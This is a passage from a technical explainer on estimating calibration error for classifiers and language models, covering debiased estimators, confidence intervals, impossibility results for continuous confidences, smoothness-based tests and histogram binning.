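Kumar and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real classifier, VGG16, an image-recognition network that was right on 64.3 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They divided 50,000 test pictures into three sets: 20,000 to recalibrate the network by Platt scaling, 5,000 to choose equal-count bins, and 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, the RMS error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. They reached the same conclusion on ImageNet when they used the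 absolute error and when they used equal-width bins. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs in ten categories, the result for the absolute error was inconclusive, because the network was right 93.1 percent of the time and the error was too small to measure well with 8,000 pictures.

The experiment is especially relevant to recalibrated systems. Platt scaling outputs a continuous range of confidences, so binned error may be low after recalibration partly because gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel out within bins.

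### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Finer bins would solve this problem if samples were unlimited, but with a limited sample, each bin holds fewer answers and its share correct varies more by chance. If a system is right exactly 90 percent of the time at confidence 0.9, the number correct among 80 such answers has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the share correct typically differs from 0.9 by a few hundredths. The binned estimate counts chance differences in either direction as calibration error.

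Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 200 answers at the table's three levels in the usual proportions: 80 at 0.9, 80 at 0.7 and 40 at 0.5. Its ECE is 0, but estimates from samples of this size average about 0.04, which is the true ECE of the miscalibrated system in the table. The miscalibrated system's own estimate from 200 answers would average about 0.06. Noise therefore adds about 0.04 to the estimate for the calibrated system and 0.02 for the miscalibrated one.

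The bias is larger for better-calibrated systems, so subtracting one estimate from another doesn't remove it. Recalibrating the forecasts in the table to 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 reduces the true error from 0.04 to zero. With 200 answers, the estimated error would fall on average from about 0.06 to about 0.04, which is half the true reduction.

Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias in realistic conditions. The true error of a real network is unknown, so they took ten image classifiers and fitted a smooth distribution to each one's confidences and a smooth curve to its calibration function. They then drew artificial samples from these fits, computed the true error using the fitted curve, and compared the estimates with it.

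One simulation kept the confidences of a network trained on CIFAR-10 but replaced its calibration function with a perfect one. It drew a million samples of 200 examples and computed the RMS error of each with 15 equal-width bins. The true error was 0, but the estimates were systematically large. In further simulations, an estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be off by 2 percentage points with 5,000 examples. With 200 examples, an estimate of 12 percent could come from a true error of 5 percent or 8 percent, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

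In simulations, a test limited to a 5 percent false alarm rate needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a calibration error of 2 percent. With fewer than 500 examples, it reliably detected only errors above 10 percent. These numbers depend on the simulated confidences, which were spread evenly from 0 to 1. But many evaluations of language models use a few hundred questions, so differences of one or two percentage points in their calibration errors mean little without further evidence.

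Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins across the three datasets. Confidences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were bunched near 1, so the lower equal-width bins held very few examples and gave poor estimates. Roelofs and colleagues also propose choosing the number of equal-count bins by starting with two and adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They reason that a dip is probably due to noise. This method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which may not hold for a checker of free-text answers.

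### Subtracting the noise

For the squared error, there is a direct correction. Let m be the number of answers with confidence s, c the true share correct at s, and ȳ the share correct in the sample. Averaged over possible samples,

E[(s − ȳ)²] = (s − c)² + c(1 − c)/m.

The first term is the squared gap we want, and the second is the variance of the sample share. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of the variance:

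(s − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1).

Dividing by m − 1 instead of m corrects for ȳ(1 − ȳ) being slightly smaller, on average, than c(1 − c). One then averages over the confidence levels, weighting each by the fraction of answers at that level.

If the table is a sample of 1,000 answers, the correction lowers the squared error from 0.003 to about 0.0024, and the RMS error from 0.055 to 0.049. If the sample had 100 answers with the same shares correct, the correction would be about 0.006, twice the uncorrected squared error, and the corrected value would be negative. A negative value means the observed gaps are smaller than chance alone would typically produce, so the sample gives no evidence of miscalibration.

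The correction also changes how many answers an evaluator needs. Suppose n answers are split about evenly among B confidence levels. Without the correction, each level adds noise of order 1/n to the estimated squared error. This noise is positive on average at every level, so the total is of order B/n. To keep that total below a fixed fraction of the true squared error, n must grow in proportion to B.

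After the correction, the error remaining at each level is roughly as likely to be negative as positive. Its size is still of order 1/n, but positive and negative errors partly cancel across levels. The sum of B such errors typically has a size of √B/n, so n needs to grow only in proportion to √B. Going from 25 levels to 100 would require four times as many answers without the correction and twice as many with it. Kumar and colleagues prove both rates, up to logarithmic factors, for estimates within 50 percent of the true squared error. The proofs require each level to have a probability of at least 1/(2B). In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the corrected estimates were much closer than the uncorrected ones to the value from the full set of 7,000 test pictures, especially with many bins or small samples.

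The correction is also needed when comparing fine bins with coarse ones. If there are 25,000 pictures, as in the ImageNet experiment, and the labels within a bin have an average variance of 0.15, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated network an uncorrected RMS error of about 0.01 with 15 bins and 0.03 with 150. Only an increase that remains after the correction is evidence that the coarser bins were hiding gaps.

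Subtracting the noise does not correct for gaps that cancel inside a bin. The debiased method estimates the true error for a system with a few fixed confidences, such as the one in the table, but for a system with continuous confidences it estimates the binned error, which may be much smaller. ECE also has no equally simple correction, because the absolute value does not split into a gap and a variance as the square does. Kumar and colleagues offer a heuristic correction that worked well in their experiments but has no guarantee.

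### A confidence interval for the RMS error

A corrected estimate still varies from sample to sample. Researchers often compute a confidence interval for it by bootstrapping: they draw many new samples from the observed one, with repeats allowed, and record how much the estimate changes. Sun and colleagues found that these intervals are unreliable when the true error is small. In simulations with 100 examples each, intervals meant to contain the true error 90 percent of the time did so much less often.

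Their alternative starts from a similar correction. It subtracts each answer's confidence from its label, multiplies these differences together for every pair of different answers in a bin, and averages the products. Chance errors in two independent answers are unrelated, so they contribute nothing to the product on average, leaving the square of the average gap. When every answer in a bin has the same confidence, this equals the debiased estimator.

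The estimate's sampling error depends on whether the system is calibrated. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a miscalibrated system, as for an ordinary average, but is of order √B/n, which is much smaller, for a calibrated one. An interval built for one case would be wrong for the other, and could also include negative values, although a squared error can't be negative. Sun and colleagues therefore build an interval for the miscalibrated case, adjust it near zero, and add zero if the estimate is small enough to be unsurprising for a calibrated system. Taking square roots then gives an interval for the RMS error.

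For DenseNet40, an image classifier tested on CIFAR-10, the estimated RMS error was 7.5 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.7 to 8.3. Temperature scaling reduced the estimate to 1.1 percent, with an interval from 0 to 2.3. The improvement is clear, but some miscalibration may remain.

The choice of interval can also change a conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated calibration error was 4.5 percent. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0 to 11.3 percent, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. The new interval ran from 0 to 8.3 percent, so the data are consistent with perfect calibration but also with an error of 8 percent.

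The method's guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows. In addition to independent draws, it rests on three assumptions:

- **A smooth calibration function.** The true share correct must not jump as confidence changes slightly.
- **Spread-out confidences.** They must cover the whole possible range, and the expected number of answers must keep growing in every bin.
- **A suitable number of bins.** If the calibration function has a bounded slope, the number must grow faster than n^(1/4), so that gaps inside a bin become negligible, but more slowly than n, so that each bin still fills up.

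With 10,000 answers, n^(1/4) is 10, so the last assumption suggests using well over 10 bins but far fewer than 10,000. The assumption is about how fast the number of bins grows with n, so it can't tell us whether 50 bins or 200 would be better. A rule of thumb in the same paper balances bias against variance by making the number of bins proportional to n^(2/5), which gives about 40 bins if the constant is 1.

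The smoothness assumption matters most because it excludes Kumar and colleagues' construction, in which the share correct jumps from 1 to 0. It is reasonable for many systems, but as Kumar and colleagues object, nobody can verify it in practice. Because the interval relies on this assumption, it is not distribution-free.

Sun and colleagues suggest using their method when a language model states the probability that its answer is correct. The assumption that confidences are spread out could then fail, since a model that gives only 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 leaves most of the range empty. With so few values, however, one can estimate the share correct at each value directly, without bins or a smoothness assumption. For the table's three levels, the same variance formula gives a 90 percent interval for the RMS error of roughly 0.02 to 0.07, which is wide even with 1,000 answers.

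### What to state with a reported figure

Both biases have been known since at least 2019, and free software for the debiased estimator has existed for as long, but practice has changed less than one might expect. Huang and colleagues studied how further training affects three open language models across up to 42 languages, and they report one ECE and one RMS error for each setting, without intervals. After one round of training, the small model Gemma2-2B had an ECE of 0.317 and an RMS error of 0.071 on a set of multiple-choice questions.

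The RMS error can't be smaller than the ECE when both are computed from the same answers and the same bins, so the two reported figures must differ in more than how they average the gaps. The paper's formulas use equal-width bins for the ECE and bins of unequal width for the RMS error, but a reader who sees only the results could easily take the lower RMS error as a sign that calibration is much better than the ECE suggests.

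A calibration figure needs five pieces of information to be interpretable:

- **The norm**: absolute, root-mean-square or maximum, and whether the figure includes a correction for noise.
- **The bins**: how many there are, and whether they have equal widths or equal counts. If the system gives only a few distinct confidences, the evaluator should use those values instead and list the share correct at each.
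- **The sample size**: the number of independent questions, which may be smaller than the number of answers.
- **An interval**: the range, the method and its assumptions. For a binned estimate of continuous confidences, the evaluator should also say whether the interval is for the binned error or the true one.
- **The source of the confidence**: a number the model stated, a probability computed from its output, or agreement among repeated answers, and whether anyone recalibrated it. Huang and colleagues, for example, computed theirs from how probable the model found each option, so their figures say nothing direct about the confidence the same model would state if asked.

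Such a report for the table might read: "The RMS calibration error was 0.049 after correction for noise (90 percent interval 0.02 to 0.07). We used 1,000 independent questions and did not bin the model's stated confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5."

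## Why expected calibration error cannot be estimated without assumptions

In Kumar and colleagues' example, fixed bins hide almost all of the calibration error. No estimator, however sophisticated, can detect it unless the evaluator assumes something about the calibration function or changes the forecast.

### Two worlds that produce the same samples

Suppose a system uses a trillion equally spaced confidences between 0 and 1, all equally often.

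In the calibrated world, each answer with confidence s is correct with probability s, independently of the others. The calibration function equals s everywhere, so the ECE is 0.

In the all-or-nothing world, the answers at any exact confidence are either all correct or all wrong. To build this world, toss a biased coin once for each of the trillion values, with probability s of "all correct" at the value s, and keep the results forever. Near 0.7, about 70 percent of the values then have only correct answers. The gap between confidence and calibration function is 0.3 at those values and 0.7 at the rest, so it averages 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. In general the average gap near s is 2s(1 − s), and with so many values the ECE is almost exactly

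∫₀¹ 2s(1 − s) ds = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the chance that at least two have exactly the same confidence is about one in two million. If no confidence repeats, each label comes from its own coin toss with probability s of "correct" in both worlds. Any estimator therefore gives practically the same distribution of results in both. A result below 1/6 is off by more than 1/6 in the all-or-nothing world, and a result above 1/6 is off by more than 1/6 in the calibrated world. So for any estimator, the chance of being off by at least 1/6 is about one half or more in at least one of the worlds.

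A larger sample would eventually help with this particular grid, since after about 1.2 million answers a repeated confidence becomes more likely than not. Repeats help because in the all-or-nothing world two answers with the same confidence always have the same label. But the choice of a trillion values was arbitrary, and for any sample size there is a grid fine enough to make repeats unlikely. The usual double-precision format has about 4.5 quadrillion possible values between 0.5 and 1.

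Apart from noise, binning can only hide calibration error, so a binned error too large to be chance shows that the ECE is high. But a sample that looks calibrated does not show that the ECE is low, because it fits equally well with a world where the answers at each confidence level are either all correct or all wrong.

### Testing whether a system is miscalibrated

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, prove a version of this for statistical tests. A test takes n answers and either reports miscalibration or does not. Suppose it reports miscalibration with probability at most α when a system is perfectly calibrated. Then, for every n, its worst-case probability of missing miscalibration is at least 1 − α among systems that have a continuous calibration function and a calibration error of at least 0.1. The threshold of 0.1 is arbitrary, and it corresponds to an ECE of 0.05 here because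 their absolute measure counts the gap once for each of the two labels.

In the worst case, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate can therefore do no better than raising an alarm at random 5 percent of the time.

The calibration function in the all-or-nothing world jumps between 0 and 1, so the proof needs a continuous substitute. It starts with a calibrated system whose confidences are evenly spread, divides the range into m narrow intervals, and bends the calibration function smoothly up or down at random in each one. Averaged over the random directions, an answer with confidence s is still correct with probability s, so a single answer from an interval gives no information about the direction there. That takes at least two answers from the same interval, and such pairs become rare as the intervals narrow.

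Ingster's method, a standard tool for such proofs, makes the argument exact. It takes the ratio of a sample's probability under the bent systems, averaged over all the directions, to its probability under the calibrated system. If the mean square of this ratio under the calibrated system is close to 1, no test can separate the two cases. For bends of a fixed height, the mean square is at most exp(Cn²/m) for some constant C, and this bound approaches 1 as m grows for fixed n.

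*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) summarises this result as showing that an estimator can be wrong by a constant even with infinite data, which is a stronger claim than the proposition supports. For any one calibration function, a binned estimate approaches the true ECE as the sample grows, provided the bins narrow slowly enough. But the evaluator can't know when the sample is large enough, because for every sample size n, some continuous calibration function varies too rapidly for the estimate to be accurate.

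### Intervals and one-to-one recalibration

An evaluator might settle for a range for the calibration function at each confidence instead of a verdict on the whole system. Gupta and colleagues consider methods that use labelled examples to attach an interval to every confidence. They require that, for any distribution, the interval at a new answer's confidence contain the calibration function's value there with probability at least 1 − α. Their Theorem 2 shows that, when no single confidence has positive probability, the interval must also contain the new answer's label with probability at least 1 − α. Since the label is 0 or 1, this forces the interval to be wide.

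Suppose an urn holds m examples drawn from the distribution, where m is far larger than n, and we treat the urn as the whole population. No two examples in the urn have the same confidence, so the calibration function at each confidence is that example's label. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including the urn's, so the interval must contain the label. When we draw n + 1 examples from the urn, we almost never pick the same one twice, and draws without repeats are distributed exactly like draws from the original distribution. The interval must therefore also contain the label when the examples come from the original distribution.

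For a system that is right half the time at every confidence, the result implies that the interval contains both 0.5 and a label of 0 or 1 with probability at least 1 − 2α. An interval that contains both is at least 0.5 wide, so the average width is at least 0.5(1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α. For 90 percent intervals (α = 0.1), this lower bound is 0.4, however many examples the method has.

Theorem 3 extends this to recalibration. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are one-to-one, so they never give two different confidences the same new value. The answers that share a confidence are therefore the same before and after recalibration, and the fraction of them that is correct does not change. If the new confidence were guaranteed to lie within ε of that fraction with probability 1 − α, an interval of width 2ε around it would meet the distribution-free requirement above. So ε must be at least 0.25 −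 α/2, or 0.2 when α is 0.1, and it cannot shrink towards zero as labelled examples are added. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of any recalibration method that fits a fixed number of parameters and has a continuous output.

Platt scaling may still work well, as it did in the table. The theorem only rules out using labelled examples alone to guarantee, for every possible distribution, that it has worked. Methods that merge many confidences into one value are not one-to-one, and some of them have distribution-free guarantees.

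### What a guarantee of low ECE requires

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025), drop the restriction to one-to-one methods. Their Theorem 4.1 covers any procedure that turns n labelled examples into a forecast, including one that trains a network on some of the examples and recalibrates it on the others. Suppose that, for every distribution, the procedure's forecast has an ECE of at most c with probability at least 1 − δ. Then for every distribution, and any γ between 0 and 1, the probability that n² or fewer values account for a share 1 − γ of the forecasts is at least

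1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n) / σ²,

where e is about 2.718 and σ² measures how unpredictable the labels are. To compute σ², take a set of questions with total probability at least γ, average the variance of Y given X while counting questions outside the set as zero, and choose the set that makes the result smallest. If every answer has a 50 percent chance of being correct, σ² is γ/4.

If there are 10,000 examples, c and δ are both 0.001, γ is one half, and every answer is a coin flip, then the probability is at least 0.91 that 100 million or fewer values cover half of the forecasts. A forecast that varies continuously never meets this condition, so no procedure that always produces such forecasts can have such a guarantee.

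The proof again uses an urn, with n² examples. The procedure is given only n of them, but its guarantee requires a low ECE on the whole urn. If it spreads its forecasts over more than about n² values, at least 1/e (37 percent) of the thinly spread examples have a confidence that no other example in the urn shares. The urn's calibration function at each of those confidences equals that one example's label. The procedure was not given most of these labels, so when labels are unpredictable, its forecasts will be far from them on average and the ECE on the urn will be too large.

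If a system uses n² confidence values equally often, a sample of n answers contains on average about 0.5 pairs with the same confidence. With many more than n² values, such pairs almost never occur. They are the only evidence about the calibration function that doesn't require an assumption about how neighbouring confidences are related.

Using fewer than n² values is necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient. The theorem's bound is also informative only when c + δ + 1/n is below about 0.046, because the variance of a 0-or-1 label is at most 0.25. It therefore doesn't restrict a procedure that guarantees an ECE of at most 0.05 with probability 0.95, which many evaluators would be glad to have.

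The three results therefore apply to different tasks. Lee and colleagues' result applies to judging an existing forecast, and it is the only one whose difficult cases all have continuous calibration functions. Gupta and colleagues' result applies to stating a range at each confidence, or to one-to-one recalibration. Rossellini and colleagues' result applies to producing a forecast with a certificate. It gives explicit numbers for a finite sample, and Rossellini and colleagues show that it implies Gupta and colleagues' result about recalibration.

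### The objection that such cases are pathological

An evaluator could reasonably ignore the possibility that a real system is always right at confidence 0.7312 and always wrong at 0.7313. Lee and colleagues sketch why the calibration function of a neural network might be smooth. They assume that the network's output is differentiable enough, that each input has only one possible label, and that the inputs with a given label form a region with a fairly regular boundary. They call the boundary condition essentially unverifiable, though plausible for photographs. They also expect drastic exceptions, such as decision trees trained on data with discrete features, where the output changes abruptly.

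They also argue that the problem becomes more relevant as models grow more complex, because complex models can represent more kinds of functions. This argument is less convincing, because a complicated rule for assigning confidences to questions can still have a smooth calibration function. Thousands of unrelated questions may receive nearly the same confidence, and their differences average out.

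An ordinary benchmark can be an all-or-nothing world. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a system always gives the same answer to the same question, with a slightly different confidence for each question. If those questions are the whole population, the answers at each exact confidence are always right or always wrong. With confidences and labels like those in the table, the ECE would be 0.356, the same as the estimate with one bin per answer. No evaluator would report that figure; they would treat the questions as a sample from a larger population in which answers with similar confidences are correct about equally often. This is a smoothness assumption, though evaluators seldom state it.

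The objection is fair as a guide to practice, but a reported ECE for continuous confidences still depends on an assumption that the data used to compute it cannot confirm. In the all-or-nothing world, reliability diagrams with 10, 15 or 50 bins would all follow the diagonal, apart from noise. The objection also counts against ECE, because if no user would treat 0.7312 and 0.7313 differently, it is odd to use a measure whose value can depend entirely on that difference. This is one reason researchers have proposed alternative measures.

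### Assuming that the calibration function is smooth

Lee and colleagues propose a test, also called T-Cal, for calibration functions that are Hölder smooth. For an exponent r of at most 1, this means that the difference between the calibration function and the confidence changes by no more than L|s − t|^r between any two confidences s and t, where L is a constant. Setting r = 1 limits the slope of this difference. A smaller r allows sharper changes, and an r above 1 also restricts the derivatives.

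For yes-or-no labels, the test works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into about n^(2/(4r+1)) equal bins.
2. Estimate the squared calibration error from these bins, subtracting the noise much as the debiased estimator does.
3. Draw artificial labels many times, using the confidences as the true probabilities, and repeat step 2 for each set. Report miscalibration if the real estimate exceeds 95 percent of the artificial ones.

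With r = 1, the number of bins grows as n^(2/5), as in Sun and colleagues' rule of thumb. The test reliably detects a calibration error larger than a constant times n^(−2r/(4r+1)), and Lee and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this rate. Halving the smallest detectable error takes about 5.7 times as many answers when r = 1, where the rate is n^(−2/5), and eight times as many when r = 1/2. As r approaches 0, so does the exponent, and extra data stops helping, which is consistent with the impossibility result for functions that are merely continuous. The constant depends on L among other things, so the rate alone isn't enough to calculate the smallest error the test can detect with 10,000 answers.

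An evaluator rarely knows r, so an adaptive version of the test uses 2 bins, then 4, then 8, and so on until there are far more bins than answers. It divides the permitted false alarm rate among these attempts. This raises the smallest detectable error by only a logarithmic factor.

T-Cal's false alarm rate does not depend on whether the calibration function is smooth, so a finding of miscalibration does not rely on that assumption. Smoothness matters only when T-Cal finds no miscalibration, because the evaluator then needs to know that the test would have detected a large error. The detection guarantee also requires confidences to be spread fairly evenly over the whole range, which is doubtful for the many systems whose confidences cluster near 1.

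In simulations with a rapidly oscillating calibration function, T-Cal missed miscalibration much less often than a test with a fixed number of bins, which did not improve as the sample grew. Lee and colleagues then applied the adaptive version of T-Cal to image classifiers. On ImageNet, they used 10,000 images for recalibration and 40,000 for testing. One network, DenseNet 161, had a binned ECE of 0.62 percent after recalibration with a polynomial and 0.63 percent after isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function. T-Cal detected miscalibration only after isotonic regression. The evidence of miscalibration can therefore differ even when the ECEs are nearly identical, although T-Cal's failure to detect miscalibration after polynomial recalibration doesn't prove that the network was calibrated.

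### Assuming bounded variation

T-Cal gives a yes-or-no result, but a user usually wants to know how large the error could be. Ciosek and colleagues construct upper bounds on ECE by assuming that the calibration function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1, is at most some known number V. This assumption is weaker than a limit on the slope because it allows the function to jump. An increasing calibration function has a total variation of at most 1. The shares correct in the table rise from 0.60 to 0.70 to 0.85, a total variation of 0.25, while in the all-or-nothing world the total variation is more than 300 billion.

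The method splits the labelled answers in two. It fits a step function to the labels in the first part by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the jumps. This amounts to binning in which the data determine the bin edges. It then uses the second part to compute the average distance between each confidence and the fitted function's value at that confidence. The upper bound is that average plus allowances for sampling error and for the distance between the fitted function and the true one.

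The allowances are large because the method has to cover every function with the permitted variation, including very irregular ones. Suppose V is 1 and the evaluator accepts a 2.5 percent chance that the allowance for fitting is too small at the points used for the fit. Ciosek and colleagues' formula then gives about 0.29 for that allowance alone when 5,000 answers go into the fit, and still about 0.05 with 5 million.

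Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify bounded variation from a finite sample, even one without noise. They defend the assumption by arguing that developers train classifiers to separate positive from negative cases, so a higher score should go with a higher chance of a positive label. That is reasonable for most systems, and small exceptions have little effect. A dip of depth 0.1 adds 0.2 to the total variation, so V = 2 allows five such dips in a function that otherwise rises from 0 to 1. Raising V from 1 to 2 increases the allowance for fitting by only about 40 percent.

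A sample can contradict either kind of assumption if the evaluator has quantified it. If accuracy clearly falls from one large bin to the next, the calibration function is not increasing, and if accuracy changes too quickly between bins, a stated limit on the slope is wrong. No sample can confirm a limit, because violations may lie between the observed confidences. Hölder smoothness with an unspecified constant L cannot be contradicted, because a large enough L fits any finite set of observations. An evaluator can check how the confidences are distributed and whether they repeat.

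### Making the forecast smooth by adding noise

Ciosek and colleagues' other method changes the system instead of relying on the assumption. Before anyone sees a confidence, the system replaces it with a random value nearby. The probability of each replacement value t, given the original confidence s, is proportional to sech((t − s)/h), a bell-shaped curve centred on s and cut off at 0 and 1. The bandwidth h sets the amount of noise. At h = 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, confidences that are not near 0 or 1 move by about 0.018 on average.

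The noisy system's calibration function at t is a weighted average of the original function around t. Averaging removes sharp changes, and Ciosek and colleagues prove that, for any original system, the slope is at most 1/(2h) and the second derivative at most 3/(2h²). For h = 2⁻⁶ the slope is at most 32, which is still steep, but the evaluator knows this limit without having to assume it.

In the all-or-nothing world, a noisy confidence of 0.7 could have come from any of billions of original values, and at about 70 percent of them the answer is always right. The share correct at 0.7 is therefore close to 0.7, and the ECE falls from 1/3 to nearly zero. The calibrated world with noise also has an ECE of nearly zero, so it no longer matters that samples from the two worlds look alike. The resulting bound applies only to the noisy system, and the original system may still have an ECE of 1/3.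 The bound is therefore useful to users only if they receive the noisy confidences.

The method estimates the calibration function at each confidence as a weighted average of nearby labels. The bound is the average distance between these estimates and the confidences, plus allowances based on the known limits on the derivatives. In theory, the bound's excess over the true ECE shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/4) under the bounded variation assumption.

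Ciosek and colleagues first measured how much the noise reduces classifier performance. They used fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT to classify film reviews and detect spam, and a vision transformer to classify CIFAR images. They adjusted the training to account for the noise. At h = 2⁻⁶, AUROC was almost unchanged on all three tasks.

However, AUROC does not capture all the harm the noise does. A forecaster that always gives the base rate of 0.74 has an ECE of zero, but this noise would raise its ECE to about 0.018, because the confidences change while the share of correct answers stays at 0.74. The noise also makes 0.97 and 0.99 harder to tell apart, which matters to a user for whom a 3 percent error rate is much worse than a 1 percent one.

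They then compared the bounds with the true calibration error on artificial data, using four invented calibration functions, up to about 10 million answers and 64 repetitions. They tested the noise-based method, the bounded-variation method, a binning method that assumes a limited slope, and the ordinary binned ECE, which has no guarantee. The noise-based method performed best of the three with guarantees, and with about 10 million answers it determined the calibration error to within about 0.02.

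The ordinary binned ECE was very competitive for three of the four functions. For the fourth, its error was large and did not shrink as the sample grew. An evaluator with real data would not know which case applied.

Ciosek and colleagues also tested four real datasets (Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, online comments and phishing messages), where the true ECE is unknown, so they could compare only the upper bounds. The noise-based method again gave the tightest bounds. Ciosek and colleagues recommend it wherever noise is acceptable and bounded variation otherwise, and they regard the problem as intractable in practice without either.

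Most evaluators of question-answering systems have far fewer than 10 million graded answers. If the margin shrinks at the theoretical rate of n^(−1/3), a margin of 0.02 with 10 million answers corresponds to about 0.2 with 10,000, which is too wide to be useful for most systems. An evaluator who has 10,000 answers and needs a guarantee would do better to have the system give only a few distinct confidences, so that each one repeats often enough to estimate how often its answers are correct.

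## Guarantees for forecasts that take only a few values

When a system gives only a few confidence values, each one recurs many times, and the share correct at each is an ordinary proportion. The 400 answers at 0.9 in the table are independent draws from all the answers the system would give at 0.9, so the number correct has a binomial distribution, whatever the questions are about. The all-or-nothing world is not a problem here because it requires far more confidence values than there are answers in the sample.

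### An interval for every level at once

If an evaluator computes a separate 90 percent interval for each of three levels, the chance that at least one of them misses the true share can be as high as 30 percent. Gupta and colleagues give intervals that hold together. Suppose there are B levels, fixed in advance, and a level has N answers with a share ȳ correct. With probability at least 1 − α, the true share at every level is within

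√(2v ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N

of the observed one, where v = ȳ(1 − ȳ) is the variance of the labels at that level. For the table, B is 3. If α is 0.1, the logarithm is about 4.5, and the half-width at 0.9 is 0.054 + 0.034, or about 0.09.

| Confidence | Share correct | Half-width | Interval | Exact binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
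| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.43 to 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.67 |

The intervals from the formula all contain the stated confidence, so they cannot rule out perfect calibration, but an exact binomial test can. If the system were right 90 percent of the time when it stated 0.9, the number correct out of 400 would average 360, with a standard deviation of 6. The observed 340 is more than three standard deviations lower, and the chance of 340 or fewer is about 0.001. Doubling this to allow for errors in either direction, and tripling it because there are three levels, gives only 0.006. The same test also rejects perfect calibration at the 0.5 level.

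The number correct at a level is binomial for every distribution, so the exact intervals in the last column, which allow each level a third of the 10 percent failure probability, have the same distribution-free guarantee as the formula. They are about half as wide, so the formula's extra width does not come from being distribution-free. The exact intervals exclude both 0.9 and 0.5. For this mix of confidences, they also put the system's ECE between about 0.01 and 0.09, which no method could do for continuous confidences without further assumptions.

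The formula is easy to use in proofs, and it gives a narrow interval when a level has many answers and nearly all are correct. For example, if there are three levels and 99 percent of the 4,000 answers at one of them are correct, the half-width at that level is 0.008. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores the variance, gives 0.023. An evaluator with a short list of confidences should still report the exact intervals.

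### Histogram binning

A system with continuous confidences can be made to give only a few. Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2001, does this and recalibrates the system at the same time. Gupta and colleagues analyse a version that uses separate data for the two tasks:

1. Split the labelled answers at random into two parts.
2. Sort the first part by confidence and choose boundaries that put equal numbers of answers in each of B bins. This step ignores the labels.
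3. Sort the second part into these bins and compute the share correct in each.
4. For a new answer, find the bin that contains its original confidence and report that bin's share correct instead.

Histogram binning replaces the forecast, so users see at most B different numbers. The binned estimate of calibration error also groups confidences but leaves the forecast unchanged.

Equal-count bins matter because the bin with the fewest answers limits the guarantee, and equal-width bins can leave some bins nearly empty. Using only the first part of the data to set the boundaries keeps the proof simple, because the labels in the second part are then independent draws within each bin and the intervals above apply. Gupta and colleagues show that the first part does not need to grow with the second. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to √(B/n), where B is the number of bins and n is the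 number of labelled answers.

### Using the same answers twice

Splitting the data requires many labelled answers. In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) calculated that, under the earlier guarantee with ten bins, an evaluator would need about 17,500 labelled answers to ensure that a new answer's confidence is within 0.1 of its bin's true share correct with probability 0.9.

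They prove that the same answers can both define the bins and supply the share of correct answers in each bin, provided that the calculation leaves out the answers that define the boundaries. Suppose there are 101 answers and the boundary is the median confidence. Given only the median, the 50 answers with lower confidence behave exactly like 50 fresh draws from the answers below that boundary. The same holds between any two boundaries. Ten bins have nine boundaries, so the method leaves out nine answers instead of reserving part of the sample to define the bins.

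With probability at least 1 − α, every bin's reported share is then within

ε = √(ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)))

of its true share, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The ECE of the new forecast is also at most ε. Ten bins now need about 2,900 answers for an error of 0.1 in every bin at once, with α = 0.1. The weaker promise about one new answer needs about 1,500. The proof assumes that no two confidences are equal, and a tiny random adjustment can break ties. If a model states only a handful of values, the evaluator can use those values as the bins.

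Gupta and Ramdas tested both versions on predicting default, using 30,000 records of credit card customers. With ten bins and 1,000 labelled cases, the forecast was within 0.05 of the observed default rate for about 79 percent of test cases without splitting and 63 percent with it. The version without splitting met the target of 0.1 with 500 cases, a third of what its guarantee requires. The split version met it with 1,000, far fewer than the 17,500 its guarantee requires. Loose steps in the proof therefore account for most of the data the earlier result seemed to need, though splitting also increased the number of cases required.

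They suggest setting B to 5 for 1,000 answers, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, which gives guaranteed errors of about 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. With 150 answers, a guarantee of 0.1 allows only one bin, so every answer gets the overall accuracy. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to confidences that language models state about their answers. For an error of 0.1, it recommends about 300 labelled answers per bin when there are 1,000 in total and about 500 when there are 20,000. The number per bin rises because more bins share the permitted failure probability.

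### Fitting a curve before binning

Histogram binning estimates each bin's share from that bin's labels alone. Kumar and colleagues reduce the noise with a method called scaling-binning, which first fits a single curve across the whole range of confidences:

1. Fit a simple recalibration curve, such as Platt scaling, to one part of the labelled answers.
2. Use a second part to choose bins that hold equal numbers of the curve's outputs.
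3. In each bin, average the curve's outputs over a third part, and report that average for every new answer in the bin.

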